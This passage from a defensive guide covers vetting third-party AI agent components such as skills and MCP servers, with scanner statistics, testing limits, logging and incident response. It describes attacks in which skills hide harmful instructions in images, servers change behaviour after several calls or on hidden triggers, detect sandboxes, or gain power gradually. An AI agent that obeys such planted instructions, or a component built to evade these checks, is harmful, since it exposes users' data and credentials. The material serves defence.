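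In the same study, Cisco's pattern scanner found 91% of the malicious skills, compared with 36% in *MalSkillBench*. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert as a malicious verdict, which probably explains part of the difference, since the scanner also flagged 55% of the harmless skills. Stronger models may improve the results. In *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), AI-Infra-Guard with the best models scored above 0.98 on a loose version of the F1 measure, but the same paper introduced the benchmark.

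Scanners can also all miss the same kind of attack. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) reports that none of the five scanners tested flagged more than 11.1% of 36 skills with harmful instructions inside images. Most of the alerts were about content that also appeared in the clean versions of the skills. A reviewer should therefore open every image that a skill shows to the model.

Adding more scanners does not give a clear verdict, because they rarely flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* covers 67,453 skill versions and three kinds of scanner. Of the skills with any warning, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three agreed on 0.69% of the collection. In *Context Matters* (2026), all five scanners flagged 33 of 27,111 skills. It seems best to treat a warning as a reason to read the file it names, and never to let a clean scan replace the six tests.

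### Why passing every test does not prove safety

If a component misbehaves at random in a share *q* of its calls, the chance that *n* test calls all look normal is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *q* of about 3/*n*, so after 100 clean calls the true rate could still be about 3%.

That calculation also holds only if the test calls resemble real ones, and an attacker can choose a trigger that the test calls don't include. Deadbugz changed only after the third call. Other code could activate only on a certain date, for a particular user name or on a machine that contains real credentials. The reviewer can set the clock forward, change the user name, plant fake keys and make more calls, but can't test every possible trigger, and some malicious programs behave normally when they detect a sandbox.

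Reading the code is the best addition to testing for a self-contained component, because any hidden trigger must already be in the package. The operator of a remote server can add one after the test.

Slow changes are also easy to miss. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes one attack in which a server gains a little more power in each session, and another in which a server returns to an old version with a known flaw. None of the three benchmarks compared in the paper covers either attack. The office should therefore compare each session with the approved copy rather than with the previous session, because many small changes could otherwise pass one at a time.

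### What to log

The office needs enough information to notice a change and to find every machine it reached.

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Component starts | Time, machine, version and digest of its folder |
| Server returns its tool list | Digest of the definitions, and the full text if it differs |
| Agent calls a tool | Tool, user, time and file name |
| Sandbox blocks something | The file or address |
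| Somebody installs or changes a component | Who did it, and the old and new digests |

The log for the invoice reader should contain file names but not the text of invoices, because invoice text would make the log worth stealing. The application should send the log to another machine where the agent can't edit it.

Alerts are easier to set up for a simple component. The invoice reader has no reason to use the network, so even one connection attempt deserves attention. Bubblewrap doesn't report such attempts, but an administrator can have the operating system's audit service record them. A general coding agent makes so many connections that the office would have to look for unfamiliar destinations instead.

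### When a component changes unexpectedly

Suppose the invoice reader's digest differs on one of the office's 20 machines. Users can't write to its folder, so somebody with administrator rights, or a program running with them, must have changed it. It may have been a colleague who forgot to record an update, but the office should assume an attack until it knows. The administrator then takes these steps:

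1. Stop the component on all 20 machines and disconnect the changed one from the network.
2. Copy the changed files, tool definitions and logs before anything overwrites them.
3. Revoke every credential the component could use or read, at the service that issued it. Deleting a token from the machine does not disable a stolen copy.
4. Search the logs for the new digest to find which machines ran the changed version, and since when.
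5. Restore the approved copy, check its digest and run the six tests again.
6. Find out how the change got in before letting anyone use the component.

The invoice reader has no credentials of its own, but whoever changed its folder may have had access to the whole machine, so the administrator should replace any keys stored on it and rebuild the machine. Somebody also has to check the invoices that the changed version read, starting with the unpaid ones.

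The office can disconnect a remote server and revoke its tokens, but can't restore the old version or inspect the new one. The office's only evidence may be the saved definitions and call logs.

### What the standards require

None of the agent guidance described here from OWASP, the Model Context Protocol or NIST requires all six tests. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Auth0, a company that sells login services, describes the Top 10 as a framework for identifying the most critical risks, so it is closer to a checklist than a certification. Its supply-chain entry covers components loaded at run time. According to the security company Aikido, the recommended defences are signed manifests, curated registries, pinned dependencies, sandboxes and a way to switch off a compromised component. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained*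 adds checks on where a component came from. These defences support the six tests, which are still needed.

One binding rule in the Model Context Protocol covers part of the repeated-call test. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that since July a server's tool list may no longer vary between connections. The full rule also forbids changes caused by other requests on the same connection, so a server that behaves as Deadbugz did would now appear to break the protocol. A list may still change over time or differ between users with different permissions, and the rule doesn't require clients to check any of this. The protocol does require clients to treat a server's labels for its own tools as unreliable unless they trust the server, so a tool marked as read-only still needs testing.

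NIST, the US standards agency, has not finished its guidance for agents. In October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* ("super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI) listed security controls for single agents and groups of agents only as proposed topics. NIST does not require organisations to use these overlays. In November, it also published a draft catalogue of attacks and defences in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) to give later guides a common vocabulary. It is accepting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

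NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the closest official match to the response steps. Its ten voluntary practices include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before an agent resumes work. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it would not cover a malicious update to the invoice reader, though the office would need to take many of the same steps.
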